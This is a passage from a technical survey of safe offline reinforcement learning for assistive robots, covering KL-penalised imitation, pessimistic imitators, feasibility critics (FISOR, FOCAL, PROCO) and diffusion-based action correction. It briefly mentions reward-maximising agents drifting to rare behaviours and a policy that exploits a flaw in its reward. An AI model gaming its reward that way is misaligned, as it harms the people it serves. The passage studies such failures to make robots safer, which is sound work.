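The experiment is weaker evidence for the gap between the imitator and a person. Even if the prior is perfect, a budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers stay silent even less often than Mixtral predicts, so the agent must be further from people than from Mixtral. That is likely, but they did not measure it. They also ran only seven training runs on one task, and discarded one 10-nat run because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward. The silent policy was simple, as the theory predicts, but not because it maximised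 reward, so the experiment does not test that part of the argument.

Readers discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong raised a different limitation, that imitation seems to work only until someone wants a machine to do what they could not do themselves. One reply was that rewards also generalise imperfectly. Another was that people can often recognise a good result even when the steps that led to it are unfamiliar. A commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where small changes fool a classifier, and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the behaviour as well as to single tokens. Nobody in the discussion tested this idea, but a feeding robot could similarly compare both its individual movements and its whole meals with the recordings.

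### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In the example below, three models assign different probabilities to what a carer would do.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
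|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach slowly | 90% | 80% | 95% | 88.3% | 80% |
| Pause | 10% | 19% | 5% | 11.3% | 5% |
| Jab | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 85%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 15% of the time. If one of the plausible models matches the carer exactly, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the carer does. Any policy within a KL budget of this imitator is then also within that budget of the carer, and it gives zero probability to actions the carer never takes.

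The method requires a person who can answer the agent's requests for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if the agent's probability of asking for help at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But a probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ meets this condition and is still 6% at step 1,000. At that rate, a feeding arm taking ten actions per second would consult a carer about once every two seconds.

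No practical version exists yet, either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake about the oxygen mask, and then even the lowest probability that any of them gives a dangerous movement would be too high.

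### Moving the anchor in language-model training

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. *ARMOR* (2026) studies continued training at the stage where further optimisation starts to make the model worse, and measures departure from the best model so far instead. It describes this as matching practice in long training runs. Performance deteriorated rapidly when departure was measured from the original base model.

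Even with the newer anchor, *ARMOR* found that the usual KL penalty could not keep training stable while the model continued to improve. The penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but the trained model can still stop producing good outputs. A feeding robot, for example, might stop making a safe but rarely rewarded movement, such as backing away.

Moving the anchor also weakens the guarantee. If each stage may make an episode at most $e$ times as likely as the previous stage did, ten stages may make it up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the original prior is unsafe in 0.01% of episodes, the bound on unsafe episodes is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A robot policy that must stay near recorded human behaviour therefore needs a fixed anchor, even if this reduces performance.

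### Tuning a policy with safe and unsafe episodes

Language-model training has also supplied a method for making an existing robot policy safer offline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and solves it for the value:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + \beta \ln Z(s) .$$

$Z(s)$, the sum in the formula's denominator, is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels in a comparison of two actions. DPO can therefore train the policy on pairs of better and worse actions without learning a separate reward or cost function.

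Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapt this to control tasks. They start with a policy that imitates high-reward episodes regardless of cost, and keep a frozen copy as $\pi_0$. The training data consist of 100 safe episodes and 20 unsafe ones. Recorded states rarely match exactly, so PREFINE creates its own pairs. For each state in a safe episode, the recorded action is the better one, $a^+$, and an action sampled from the current policy is the worse one, $a^-$. In unsafe episodes the roles are reversed. Training minimises

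$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. On safe episodes it also subtracts $\lambda \ln \pi(a^+ \mid s)$, an ordinary imitation term. Without this term the cost fell, but so did the reward, sharply and within the first 10,000 training steps.

The frozen policy is unsafe here, so staying close to it preserves skill but not safety, which has to come from the labelled episodes. Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. The table shows their normalised results, averaged over the tasks in each family, with plain imitation of the safe episodes for comparison.

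| | Frozen policy: reward | Frozen policy: cost | Safe imitation: reward | Safe imitation: cost | PREFINE: reward | PREFINE: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 7 tasks | 0.83 | 6.71 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 5 tasks | 0.93 | 4.17 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

PREFINE met the cost limit on all but one of the 12 tasks, a car driving in circles, where the cost was 1.23. Average reward fell by about a fifth in the first family of tasks and a third in the second, although Verma and colleagues describe the method as keeping expert-level reward. On one running task, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

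PREFINE's advantage over simply copying safe episodes is also uncertain. The two methods are almost equal in Bullet-Safety-Gym. PREFINE is much safer in Safety-Gymnasium, but the imitation baseline there is surprisingly poor. On HalfCheetah, that baseline has a cost of 4.10 and a reward of 0.57, whereas the BC-Safe baseline of Liu and colleagues had a cost of 0.54 and a reward of 0.88. The smaller number of training episodes may explain part of this difference. PREFINE had a cost of 0.15 and a reward of 0.86 on the same task, so it was safer than BC-Safe for about the same reward.

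PREFINE needs no new environment steps for tuning, and took about 1.5 hours on one task where two other offline methods took more than ten. However, its labels can be wrong, because they treat the current policy's action as worse than the one in a safe episode and better than the one in an unsafe episode, which isn't always true. Verma and colleagues report that about 62% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah still had contradictory cost labels after 200,000 training steps, down from 70% early on. Each label also covers a whole episode, so if a feeding arm moves carefully for 199 steps and then jabs, the careful movements are marked as unsafe too.

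## Combining the generative model with a learned estimate of danger

PREFINE's labels cover whole episodes, so they don't identify which actions were dangerous. A generative model trained on a mix of safe and unsafe episodes can't identify them either, because it learns only how common each action is. Suppose the feeding arm rushed the last few centimetres in 60% of recorded meals and backed away from a coughing person in 1%. The model would learn that rushing is common and backing away is rare, even though backing away is safer.

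A safety critic adds the estimate of danger that the generative model lacks. LSPC's critic estimates total future cost, whereas several newer methods estimate whether the agent can still avoid every future violation.

### The feasible set

The *feasible set* contains every state from which some policy can avoid all future violations. Suppose a robot arm holds a spoon two centimetres from someone's lips and can brake at 0.5 m/s², and a violation means the spoon reaches the lips while still moving. The state is feasible if the spoon is approaching at 10 cm/s, because it can stop within one centimetre, but infeasible at 20 cm/s, because stopping takes four.

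Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, define the set with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad \mathcal{S}_f = \{\, s : V_h^*(s) \le 0 \,\}.$$

The maximum is the constraint value at the worst moment of an episode that starts in $s$, and the minimum is over policies. If this value is positive even under the best policy, the state is infeasible.

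A designer could instead add up future costs and call a state feasible if the total is zero. But costs are never negative, so a learned total almost never equals exactly zero, and small errors make safe states look infeasible. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, reward was lower on all eight, and the normalised cost on a drone task rose from 0.55 to 5.12.

### Learning the critic from recorded actions only

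The DSRL data include costs but no graded measure of how close a state is to a violation. Zheng and colleagues therefore set $h=-1$ for safe states and $h=25$ for violations. They train a network $Q_h(s,a)$, which Keswani and colleagues call the *hazard critic*, to match the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Repeated training carries the high value of a violation back to the states that lead to it.

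$V_h(s')$ should be the lowest hazard of any action in the next state. Searching all possible actions for it would favour unrecorded ones whose hazard the network underestimates. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fitting $V_h$ to recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L(u) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,u^2 & u > 0 \\ 0.9\,u^2 & u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

The loss penalizes $V_h$ nine times as heavily for overestimating a recorded action's hazard as for underestimating it by the same amount, so $V_h$ settles towards the low end of the recorded hazards.

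The fitted value is more cautious than the true minimum. Suppose some recorded actions in a state lead straight to a violation and the others are harmless. The true minimum is −1 as long as one action is harmless. The fitted value is about −0.7 if 10% of the actions are harmful and −0.3 if 20% are. It becomes positive above about 27%, and the critic then classifies the state as infeasible even though most recorded actions there were safe. An ordinary average would become positive at 4%.

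Discounting lowers the critic's estimate of distant danger. If a violation is certain to happen in $k$ steps, the state's value is $-1 + 26\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this falls below zero when the violation is more than 324 steps away. For a feeding arm that takes ten actions per second, 324 steps is about 32 seconds, which is longer than a simulated meal in Assistive Gym.

### Asking a generator for a low cost

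The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) does without a critic and gives the generator a cost target. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it so that one trained model can adapt to different cost limits. *CORMA* (2026) describes how the program updates the requested reward $R$ and cost $C$ after every step:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t .$$

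If the feeding arm starts with a cost budget of 10 and presses too hard at three steps, its target for the rest of the meal is 7. The budget covers the whole remaining episode, so an arm with budget left can still press too hard at the next step.

CDT also follows its cost target only loosely. When later work adopted the stricter DSRL limits, CDT's normalised cost rose from 1.08 to 2.09 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and from 0.59 to 1.45 on MetaDrive. If CDT had ignored the target, its normalised cost would have risen about 3.4-fold, so it did reduce its raw cost, but not enough to meet the new limit on average.

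*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of generators that work from reward and cost targets. These generators can't join good parts of different episodes, a problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues also described, and they struggle when the two targets conflict. For example, a designer may request a very high reward and zero cost when no recorded episode achieved both. The method, Goal-Assisted Stitching, relabels and augments the data at the level of single transitions. It then learns goal functions that estimate the best reward and cost achievable from the data, and uses these estimates instead of targets chosen by a person. It fits the goal functions with the same kind of lopsided error that Zheng and colleagues use for the hazard critic.

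### FISOR: a diffusion model weighted by feasibility

Zheng and colleagues use the hazard critic to decide what a diffusion policy should copy. Their method, FISOR, multiplies each recorded action's probability by a weight:

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{3(Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s))} & \text{state feasible, } Q_h(s,a) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{state feasible, } Q_h(s,a) > 0 \\ e^{-5(Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s))} & \text{state infeasible.} \end{cases}$$

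$Q_r$ and $V_r$ are learned estimates of future reward. In a feasible state, FISOR discards actions that the critic predicts are unsafe and favours the most rewarding of the rest. In an infeasible state, a violation is unavoidable, so FISOR ignores reward and favours the actions that reduce the violation most.

Training then multiplies the diffusion model's usual error on each recorded action by $w(s,a)$. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the model samples from the weighted distribution exactly. With this weighting, FISOR doesn't need a separate classifier to guide the denoising. At run time it samples 16 actions and carries out the one with the lowest hazard.

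When Zheng and colleagues set the weight of the rule for infeasible states to zero, the policy never learned to recover. The normalised cost of a button-pressing task rose from 0.26 to 4.61, and five of the six tasks tested exceeded their limits. Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian also pushed five of the six over the limit, so the more flexible model did improve safety on these tasks.

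FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors in the reward critic. If the critic overrates an action by 0.5, the action's weight is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times too large. Keswani and colleagues derive the effect on training when the critic's errors are Gaussian. At FISOR's setting, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 give the update a standard deviation of 2.9 times its mean, and errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise this to 90 times. FISOR caps the weights at 100 in feasible states, which limits the effect of these errors, but all actions that reach the cap then get the same weight.

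### FOCAL's split objective

Keswani and colleagues introduced Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning (FOCAL), which replaces the diffusion model with a CVAE and the exponential weights with the critics' gradients. For each recorded action $a$, the CVAE produces a reconstruction $\hat a$, and training minimises

$$\begin{cases} \|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0 \\ \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0 \end{cases}$$

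plus the CVAE's usual KL term. In feasible states the loss pulls the reconstruction towards higher reward, and in infeasible states towards lower hazard. The squared distance keeps it near the recorded action in both cases. Each recorded action therefore involves only one critic, and the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between reward and danger.

FOCAL skips recorded actions that are unsafe in a feasible state, because copying them would be harmful. It also skips actions that look safe in an infeasible state, because the two hazard estimates then contradict each other. These contradictions made up less than 5% of the training data on the simulated four-legged runner, and including them there made little difference.

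Setting the derivative of the first line to zero gives the point where the two pulls balance:

$$\hat a^* = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s, \hat a^*).$$

The feasible case has no hazard term, so this shift can make a safe action unsafe. Suppose a recorded movement of 8 millimetres has a hazard of −0.1, the reward critic shifts it to 9 millimetres, and hazard rises by 0.2 per millimetre. The new target has a hazard of +0.1. Keswani and colleagues prove that the hazard of such a target exceeds zero by at most an amount proportional to $\lambda_r$. The proof doesn't cover the actions the decoder produces at run time.

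When clipped exponential weights replaced FOCAL's gradient-based objective and everything else stayed the same, the policy exceeded the cost limit at several points in training on both tasks tested. With the gradient-based objective, it stayed below the limit.

### Choosing among 16 decoded actions

At run time, FOCAL narrows the distribution from which it draws the latent variable when the hazard critic rates the state as dangerous. The standard deviation is

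$$\sigma_z(s) = \min\{1,\ \max\{0.1,\ -V_h(s)\}\}.$$

Suppose that just before the spoon reaches the mouth, the critic gives $V_h(s) = -0.3$. The invented values below show how FOCAL chooses an action:

1. It sets the standard deviation to 0.3 and draws 16 latent variables.
2. It decodes them into 16 movements and estimates the hazard and reward of each.
3. It rejects every movement with a hazard above zero.
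4. It carries out the remaining movement with the highest estimated reward.

| Candidate (5 of the 16) | Hazard $Q_h$ | Reward $Q_r$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward 12 mm | 0.80 | 9.1 | rejected |
| Forward 9 mm | −0.05 | 8.4 | carried out |
| Forward 6 mm | −0.40 | 7.2 | allowed |
| Forward 3 mm | −0.70 | 5.5 | allowed |
| Back 5 mm | −0.95 | 1.0 | allowed |

If the person suddenly leans forward and $V_h$ jumps to 4, FOCAL draws its 16 candidates from the narrowest distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all 16 have hazards above zero, it picks the one with the lowest hazard, regardless of reward.

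From the same five candidates in the first state, FISOR's rule would have selected the backward movement. This may partly explain why FISOR earns lower reward on many tasks. FOCAL's choice leaves a much smaller margin for error, because the 9-millimetre movement would be unsafe if the critic had underestimated its hazard by only 0.06.

More candidates also give the critic more chances to be wrong. If all 16 movements were dangerous and the critic wrongly passed each one with an independent probability of 10%, at least one would pass 81% of the time. Real errors on similar movements are correlated, which lowers this figure. In *DiDrive*, a paper on self-driving cars, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that when a diffusion model samples actions unlike those in the data, filtering them with a value function can amplify the function's errors.

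Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL's hazard critic on the actions FOCAL carried out. On three tasks, the critic had rated the action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were later followed by a violation. Some of those violations may still have been avoidable at that point, so later choices may explain part of the error. The critic also rated 22% to 32% of the safe steps on these tasks as infeasible.

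The evidence for narrowing the latent distribution is less convincing. Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive width with fixed widths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on four tasks, and only the adaptive version met the limit on all four. However, on the drone corridor task, narrower fixed widths were less safe, with normalised costs of 0.80 at width 1, 1.26 at 0.5 and 1.33 at 0.1. Latent variables near the centre decode to typical recorded behaviour, which need not be safe. The adaptive version scored 0.58, but its standard deviation across training runs was 0.38, so the ranking could change with more runs.

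FOCAL also clips every latent coordinate to ±0.5, which the formula does not show. At the widest setting, this puts about 62% of the coordinates exactly on a boundary.

### Results by task family

The table gives average results from Keswani and colleagues on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. Each cell shows normalised reward, then normalised cost.

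| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of all the data | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FISOR and FOCAL met the limit on all 26 tasks, while LSPC exceeded it on 11 and CDT on 16. This is good evidence that estimating feasibility makes offline policies safer on average than a cost target does. The scores for cloning, CDT and FISOR match those Zheng and colleagues published in 2024 on every task the two papers share, so the table probably doesn't replicate those results independently.

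FOCAL's reward advantage over FISOR is uneven across tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, the two had the same average cost, and FOCAL's average reward was 0.14 higher. More than half of that difference came from one task with a one-legged hopping robot, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. On the two button-pressing tasks, both methods met the cost limits but earned rewards of about zero, close to the lowest in the data.

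On the MetaDrive driving tasks, FOCAL has no advantage in reward, and its average cost is almost three times FISOR's. LSPC earns much more reward there but exceeds the cost limit on six of the nine tasks.

FOCAL is much faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps in the timing test on the walking robot, compared with about 18 for FISOR. A feeding arm that takes ten actions per second has 100 seconds for 1,000 steps, so either method would be fast enough on similar hardware. The difference matters more for robots that take more actions per second or have weaker onboard computers.

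### What 60 test episodes can show

Each score comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each. A policy whose average cost counts as safe can still commit many violations. On Safety-Gymnasium, a normalised cost of 0.39 is a cost of 3.9 per episode, or about four violations if each violation adds 1 to the cost.

Averaging can also hide a bad training run. On the harder of the two tasks in which a car must reach a goal, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two must have been close to zero. The table lists the task as safe, even though one of the three trained policies had nearly twice the allowed cost.

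Even a perfect record over 60 episodes would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a policy violates safety in a fraction $p$ of independent episodes, it has no violations in 60 episodes with probability $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\% .$$

For a person who eats three meals a day, this would be about one violation a week. The calculation also treats the 60 episodes as tests of one policy, but a robot would run only one of the three trained policies, and 20 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 13.9%.

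### Generating the examples that the data lack

Generative models can help supply or rebalance the examples of danger that a hazard critic needs. OASIS (2024) uses a conditional diffusion model to generate a training set weighted towards low cost and high reward, and an offline learner then trains on it. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates bad examples instead. Its CVAE produces actions that a classifier marks as unsafe or unlike the data, and the critics are trained to predict high cost and low reward for them.

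Careful data collection makes dangerous examples scarce. If a carer grabs the robot arm whenever it is about to hit someone, the recording ends just before the collision would have happened. Its last state has no cost, although the arm could not have stopped by itself. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* by removing every violation from the data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

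With violations removed from the data, FISOR's average normalised cost was 10.70, compared with 4.44 for plain cloning. Every remaining state has $h=-1$, so the hazard critic rates everything as feasible and FISOR optimises only for reward. Restoring 10% of the violations lowered its cost only to about 7.

FOCAL did better on a milder version of the problem. Keswani and colleagues trained it on the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost for three running and hopping tasks. These episodes still had an average cost of 10 to 19, so the critic's training data included violations. Episodes with no violations make up less than 3% of the data for these tasks. FOCAL had no measurable cost on any of the three tasks, but its reward on the hopping task fell from 0.83 to 0.27.

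Xue and colleagues propose a method called PROCO, which creates unsafe examples from a written description of danger:

1. A language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to leave a margin.
2. PROCO checks the program against 100 real unsafe examples that Xue and colleagues kept for this purpose. The program should flag all of them, and also 10% to 30% of the safe data.
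3. If it fails, the language model receives the percentages and revises the program, up to ten times.
4. Several networks learn from the recorded data to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, PROCO predicts one step ahead with slightly randomised actions and keeps the results that the program labels as unsafe.
5. The hazard critic trains on the recorded and the invented examples. The reward critic and the policy train only on recorded data.

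In one task's description, being within 0.3 metres of a hazard counted as unsafe. The first program flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second widened the distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. Xue and colleagues accepted the third, which used 0.45 metres.

The margin makes up for weak predictions. If the program already labels nearby states as unsafe, a single predicted step is often enough to reach one, so prediction errors don't build up. The average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41 when the model predicted five steps instead of one, and it was 1.51 without the instruction to leave a margin.

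Adding PROCO to FISOR cut the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60 and met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, without new environment steps. But the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and was about zero on several tasks with a simulated car. A feeding robot with the same trade-off could injure people less often because its arm rarely reaches their mouths, but it would also rarely feed them.

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO's invented examples never change the critic's rating of a recorded state from infeasible to feasible. They conclude that PROCO can't make a policy less safe by causing the critic to underestimate danger. Policies can still become less safe in other ways. When Xue and colleagues added PROCO to LSPC, the cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 on the two-legged walking task and from 2.19 to 5.86 on the hopping task.

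PROCO also requires that the danger be detectable from the robot's readings. A program can check a distance or a speed, but if the feeding arm has no force sensor, the program can't determine how hard the spoon is pressing, however the danger is described. Xue and colleagues add that the method doesn't yet work from camera images.

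## Correcting single actions with a diffusion model while the robot runs

A diffusion model can also correct an action that a person or another controller has already chosen, just before the robot carries it out. Yoneda and colleagues developed this method for *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a machine control the robot together. The person, called the *pilot*, proposes an action, and the model, called the *copilot*, moves it towards the good behaviour recorded in demonstrations. Training the copilot requires these demonstrations, but no reward, list of possible goals or access to the pilot.

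### Partial diffusion

The method adds some noise to the proposed action, but not enough to erase it, and then removes the noise:

1. The designer picks a *forward diffusion ratio* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $K$ noise levels in total, the method uses level $k = \gamma K$.
2. The copilot blends the proposed action $a^h$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, as in training:

$$\tilde a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a^h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon .$$

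3. Starting from $\tilde a$, a diffusion model trained on good demonstrations runs its last $k$ denoising steps, given the current state.
4. The robot carries out the result, and the process starts again with the next action.

Yoneda and colleagues used 50 noise levels, so $\gamma = 0.4$ means adding noise up to level 20 and then running 20 denoising steps. At $\gamma = 0$ the action is unchanged, and at $\gamma = 1$ the noise erases the pilot's proposal, so the model generates an action independently of it. Between these extremes, raising $\gamma$ reduces *fidelity*, closeness to what the pilot proposed, and increases *conformity*, closeness to the demonstrations.

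If the denoiser is perfect and adds fresh randomness at each step, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the corrected action $a$:

$$p(a \mid \tilde a, s) \ \propto\ p_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tilde a - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_k)}\right).$$

This multiplies the prior by an exponential, as the best policy under a KL penalty does, but the exponential here favours actions close to the noisy proposal instead of actions with a high value.

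### A proposal between two safe paths

In the drinking-straw example, half of the recorded movements pass the straw on the left ($a=-1$) and half on the right ($a=+1$), while 0 is a collision. Suppose a controller proposes 0.2, which still hits the straw. With $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ and a noise draw of 0.3, the noisy action is

$$\tilde a = 0.707 \times 0.2 + 0.707 \times 0.3 = 0.354 .$$

The odds of right against left are then $\exp\bigl(2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tilde a/(1-\bar\alpha_k)\bigr) = e^{1} \approx 2.7$. The corrected movement misses the straw either way, passing it on the right with a probability of 73% and on the left otherwise.

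The table averages over all noise draws, and adds a proposal of 0.8, which is already close to the right-hand path.

| Noise level | 0.2 ends on the right | 0.8 ends on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$) | 72% | 99% |
| Medium ($\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$) | 56% | 73% |
| High ($\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$) | 51% | 54% |

More noise brings the probabilities of choosing left and right closer to equal. The copilot also draws new noise for every action, so an arm directly in front of the straw could switch between left and right until its position made one side clearly more likely.

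A trained network is less reliable than this ideal denoiser. Yoneda and colleagues found that adding only a little noise leaves actions close to the proposal but far from the demonstrations, so a proposal of 0.2 might still hit the straw. This is probably because training almost never included a slightly noisy action near 0.

### How far an action can move

Yoneda and colleagues also give a bound on the distance between the proposal and the corrected action $\hat a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

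$$\|a^h - \hat a\|^2 \ \le\ \sigma_k^2\bigl(C\sigma_k^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d \ln\delta} - 2\ln\delta\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $C$ limits the size of the network's output. The bound grows with the noise, so a smaller $\gamma$ guarantees a smaller correction.

This guarantee is weak in practice. For a two-dimensional action with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound allows the action to move by 1.8 even if $C$ is zero, which is almost the full range of a component that runs from −1 to 1. The bound also comes from work on image editing that used a different form of diffusion, which adds noise without shrinking the original. Yoneda and colleagues say only that the two forms share a mathematical intuition.

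### Results with simulated pilots and people

The main tests used two simulated spacecraft tasks. The pilot must land on a pad in Lunar Lander and reach a point above the ground in Lunar Reacher. Only the pilot knew where the target was. The "delayed" pilot was a trained policy that repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The "noisy" pilot acted at random 30% of the time in Lunar Lander and 60% of the time in Lunar Reacher. Crashes in the table include flying out of bounds.

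| Task and pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, delayed | 21% | 75% | 77% | 10% |
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 21% | 68% | 28% | 8% |
| Lunar Lander, 17 people | 1.8% | 32% | 98% | 61% |
| Lunar Reacher, delayed | 31% | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| Lunar Reacher, noisy | 14% | 45% | 77% | 38% |
| Lunar Reacher, 17 people | 17% | 35% | 83% | 65% |

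The copilot helped in every case, but people still crashed in most of their attempts. The simulated pilots were experts with added faults, so many of their actions were already good. Beginners probably made errors that were harder for the copilot to correct.

As $\gamma$ increased, success with the simulated pilots peaked and then fell, because the copilot's corrections began to override the pilot's goal. Crashes in Lunar Lander generally kept falling, so the best $\gamma$ for the task is not the best for safety.

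In a third task, a simulated arm pushed a block to one of two targets. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the delayed pilot's success rate rose from 42% to 74%, but an expert pilot's fell from 99% to 95%. All the expert's failures were timeouts, so the copilot never sent the expert's block to the wrong target.

A pilot that always proposed zero movement had a worse result. The block never reached either target without a copilot, but with one it reached the correct target in 41% of episodes and the wrong one in about 53%. If a person using a feeding arm let go of the joystick to rest, a copilot like this could keep moving the spoon towards them.

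Yoneda and colleagues also asked 14 people to place a ring on one of two posts with a real robot arm. When the diffusion model corrected their actions, success rose from 89% to 100%, and the average time fell from 209 to 144 control steps. A trial counted as a failure if it took more than 500 steps, so the experiment measured speed and completion but not harm.

### Correcting a reinforcement learning policy

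Partial diffusion needs only a state and a proposed action, so a designer can replace the person's command with the output of a reinforcement learning policy without changing the policy or the diffusion model.

The simulated pilots were reinforcement learning policies, trained with SAC, with delays or random actions added, so the results show that the copilot can correct errors that occur at random. A policy that exploits a flaw in its reward makes the same error whenever it reaches the same situation. Yoneda and colleagues did not test this kind of error.

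Yoneda and colleagues also tested the SAC policies without added faults. In Lunar Reacher, correction cut crashes from 44% to 32% and raised success from 49% to 55%. In Lunar Lander, crashes fell from 12% to 8%, a difference that could be chance with 300 episodes. The diffusion model was trained on the same policies' successful episodes, so part of the gain may come from imitating only successes. They give this filtering as the reason corrected expert policies often did better than the originals.

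Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, object that methods like this need a competent model first, and that once such a model exists, human control is often no longer the limiting factor. The same objection applies to policies, because if the diffusion model can do the task, a designer could replace the policy with it, as Tytarenko did. Correction is more useful when the policy has information that the model lacks, such as which of the two targets to push the block towards.

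Sha and colleagues avoid needing an expert by training a small corrective policy in simulation, using less than five minutes of recorded human control to imitate the pilot. This method needs fewer demonstrations, but the corrective policy learns by trial and error, which requires new environment steps.

### The environment steps behind the demonstrations

Correcting an action takes no extra environment steps, but producing the demonstrations took many. Yoneda and colleagues trained the experts for 3 million steps on the spacecraft tasks and 1 million on block pushing, then recorded 10 million steps for each spacecraft task and 3 million for each of the two block targets. The total is at least 13 million steps per spacecraft task and 7 million for block pushing, not counting the failed episodes they discarded.

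*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later needed much less data for a similar method. It used 200,000 recorded steps for each simulated task, although these also came from trained policies. For a real peg-insertion task, two operators recorded 180 demonstrations, about 62,000 steps, in an hour.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DexterityGen*, went in the other direction. To train a controller for a robot hand, they recorded 10 billion simulated steps, equal to 31.7 years of real time. Their controller, DexGen, samples finger movements from the product

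$$p(\Delta x \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(-\text{Dist}(\Delta x, \Delta x_{\text{input}})\bigr),$$

where $\Delta x_{\text{input}}$ is the commanded movement. This is the same kind of compromise as partial diffusion, but it uses the distance from the command itself instead of from a noisy copy.

### When the correction removes the safe action

Because the diffusion model favours common actions, it can undo a safe but rare one. Suppose a person steering a feeding arm starts to cough and pulls the spoon back. The model's inputs do not include the cough, and in recorded states with the same inputs, carers moved the spoon forward ($+1$) 99% of the time and back ($-1$) 1% of the time. With a perfect denoiser, the correction turns the retreat into a forward movement about 84% of the time at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ and about 2% of the time at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$.

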